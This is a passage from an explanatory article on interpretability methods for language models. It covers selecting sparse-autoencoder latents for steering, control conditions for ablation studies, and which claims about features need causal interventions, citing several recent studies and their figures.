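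To test the score, they steered the model with each latent, starting from 50 opening phrases, and measured how often the model generated words related to the intended concept. Discarding latents with low output scores raised the average success rate, including in later layers. According to Guo and colleagues, this study and others find that evidence from a latent's activations rarely coincides with evidence from its effects on the output.

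A clear label is only weak evidence that a latent will be useful for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models. They scored each SAE's latents on how well a language model could predict when they fire, and on how well they steered the model's text. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two scores was 0.30, so, ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair steered better about 65% of the time. When they instead chose latents by how much each one changed the model's confidence in its next token, steering improved and the correlation disappeared. The study compared whole SAEs, so it doesn't give a correlation for individual latents.

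*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several methods and tasks, that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores was not the best way to steer a model. Latents with directions similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well, possibly because the SAE had split one concept among several latents. If so, a ranking could miss useful ones.

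Researchers can combine both kinds of evidence. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first ranks latents by how much more often they fire on task prompts than on neutral ones, and keeps the top 300. It then steers with each latent on held-out prompts and discards the latents that barely change the output probabilities. The cutoff is a total absolute change of 0.01 across all tokens, equivalent to moving half a percentage point of probability from some tokens to others. This filter doesn't check whether the remaining latents have the intended effect.

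### What should an ablation be compared with?

An ablation can damage a model for reasons unrelated to the concept under study. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which AlKhamissi and colleagues applied a method neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They used t-tests to select units that responded more strongly to language than to control text, then ablated them. The model became significantly worse at language tasks, and they concluded that the units formed a "language network".

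*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) disputes this conclusion. Setting units to zero can push the activations into a range that never occurs in normal use, which may harm performance regardless of what the units do. The t-tests may also have selected outlier neurons, and removing these could explain the damage even if the model has no language network. One remedy is mean ablation, which replaces a feature's activation with its average instead of zero and usually disturbs the model less.

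A control intervention helps distinguish specific effects from general damage. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer* compares selected units with both random units and the units least active during the task. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) also uses the least active units as a control. It ablated units selected for theory of mind (reasoning about what others believe) in 20 models, and concluded that these units also contribute to understanding implied meaning. It tested basic language skills as well, because a specific effect should leave them intact.

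Ablating the least active units may be too weak a control. If a unit's activation is already near zero, setting it to zero hardly changes anything, so almost any other ablation will look more damaging. A better control changes the activations by about as much as the intervention being tested. For an SAE latent, that could mean ablating random latents that are similarly active on the same prompts.

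A steering effect that grows steadily with strength is weak evidence that a particular feature matters, because pushing harder in almost any direction tends to change the output more. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) steered features that predicted a model's errors on multiple-choice questions, using strengths of one, two and four standard deviations. For one type of selected feature, the size of the effect rose at each step in 51.8% of 8,256 cases, compared with about one in six expected if strength made no difference. But random active features, used as controls, showed the same pattern in 46.6% of cases.

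### Which claims need an intervention?

A researcher needs an intervention to support any claim about what would happen if a feature changed, such as the claim that ablating a latent will stop the model from refusing, or that the model refuses because the latent fires. Under the two-part definition that Ronge and colleagues adopt, the claim that a latent represents harm also needs an intervention.

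The intervention also has to match the claim. Steering a latent far beyond its usual range can show that its direction can change the output, but ablating the latent on ordinary prompts gives better evidence that the model normally relies on it. An ablation with no effect doesn't rule out that the latent contributes to the output, because correlated latents may supply the same information.

A feature used for monitoring only has to predict the outcome, so no intervention is needed. Ferrando and colleagues used a t-statistic to choose a latent in Gemma 2B that differed between correct and incorrect answers. It predicted errors on held-out questions with an AUROC of 0.73, and this result would be valid even if ablating the latent had no effect on the output. Monitoring requires the association to last, however. In the two-neuron example, $a$ predicts the output as well as $b$ while their activations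 are equal, but if further training or a new kind of prompt makes them differ, only $b$ will still predict it. Regular checks on new prompts would reveal the change.

Describing data doesn't need an intervention either. When Jiang and colleagues use latents to find how two sets of documents differ, the model only processes the documents, so a latent's effect on the model's output is irrelevant. The finding is correct if the documents differ in the way the latent's label describes.

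Separation is a reasonable way to find candidate latents for changing a model's behaviour, but attribution is another. In the running example, 200 backward passes would give attributions for all 16,384 latents, including those that separate the groups poorly. Choosing the latents with the largest attributions is also a form of selection, so the researcher still needs to measure their effects on held-out prompts.
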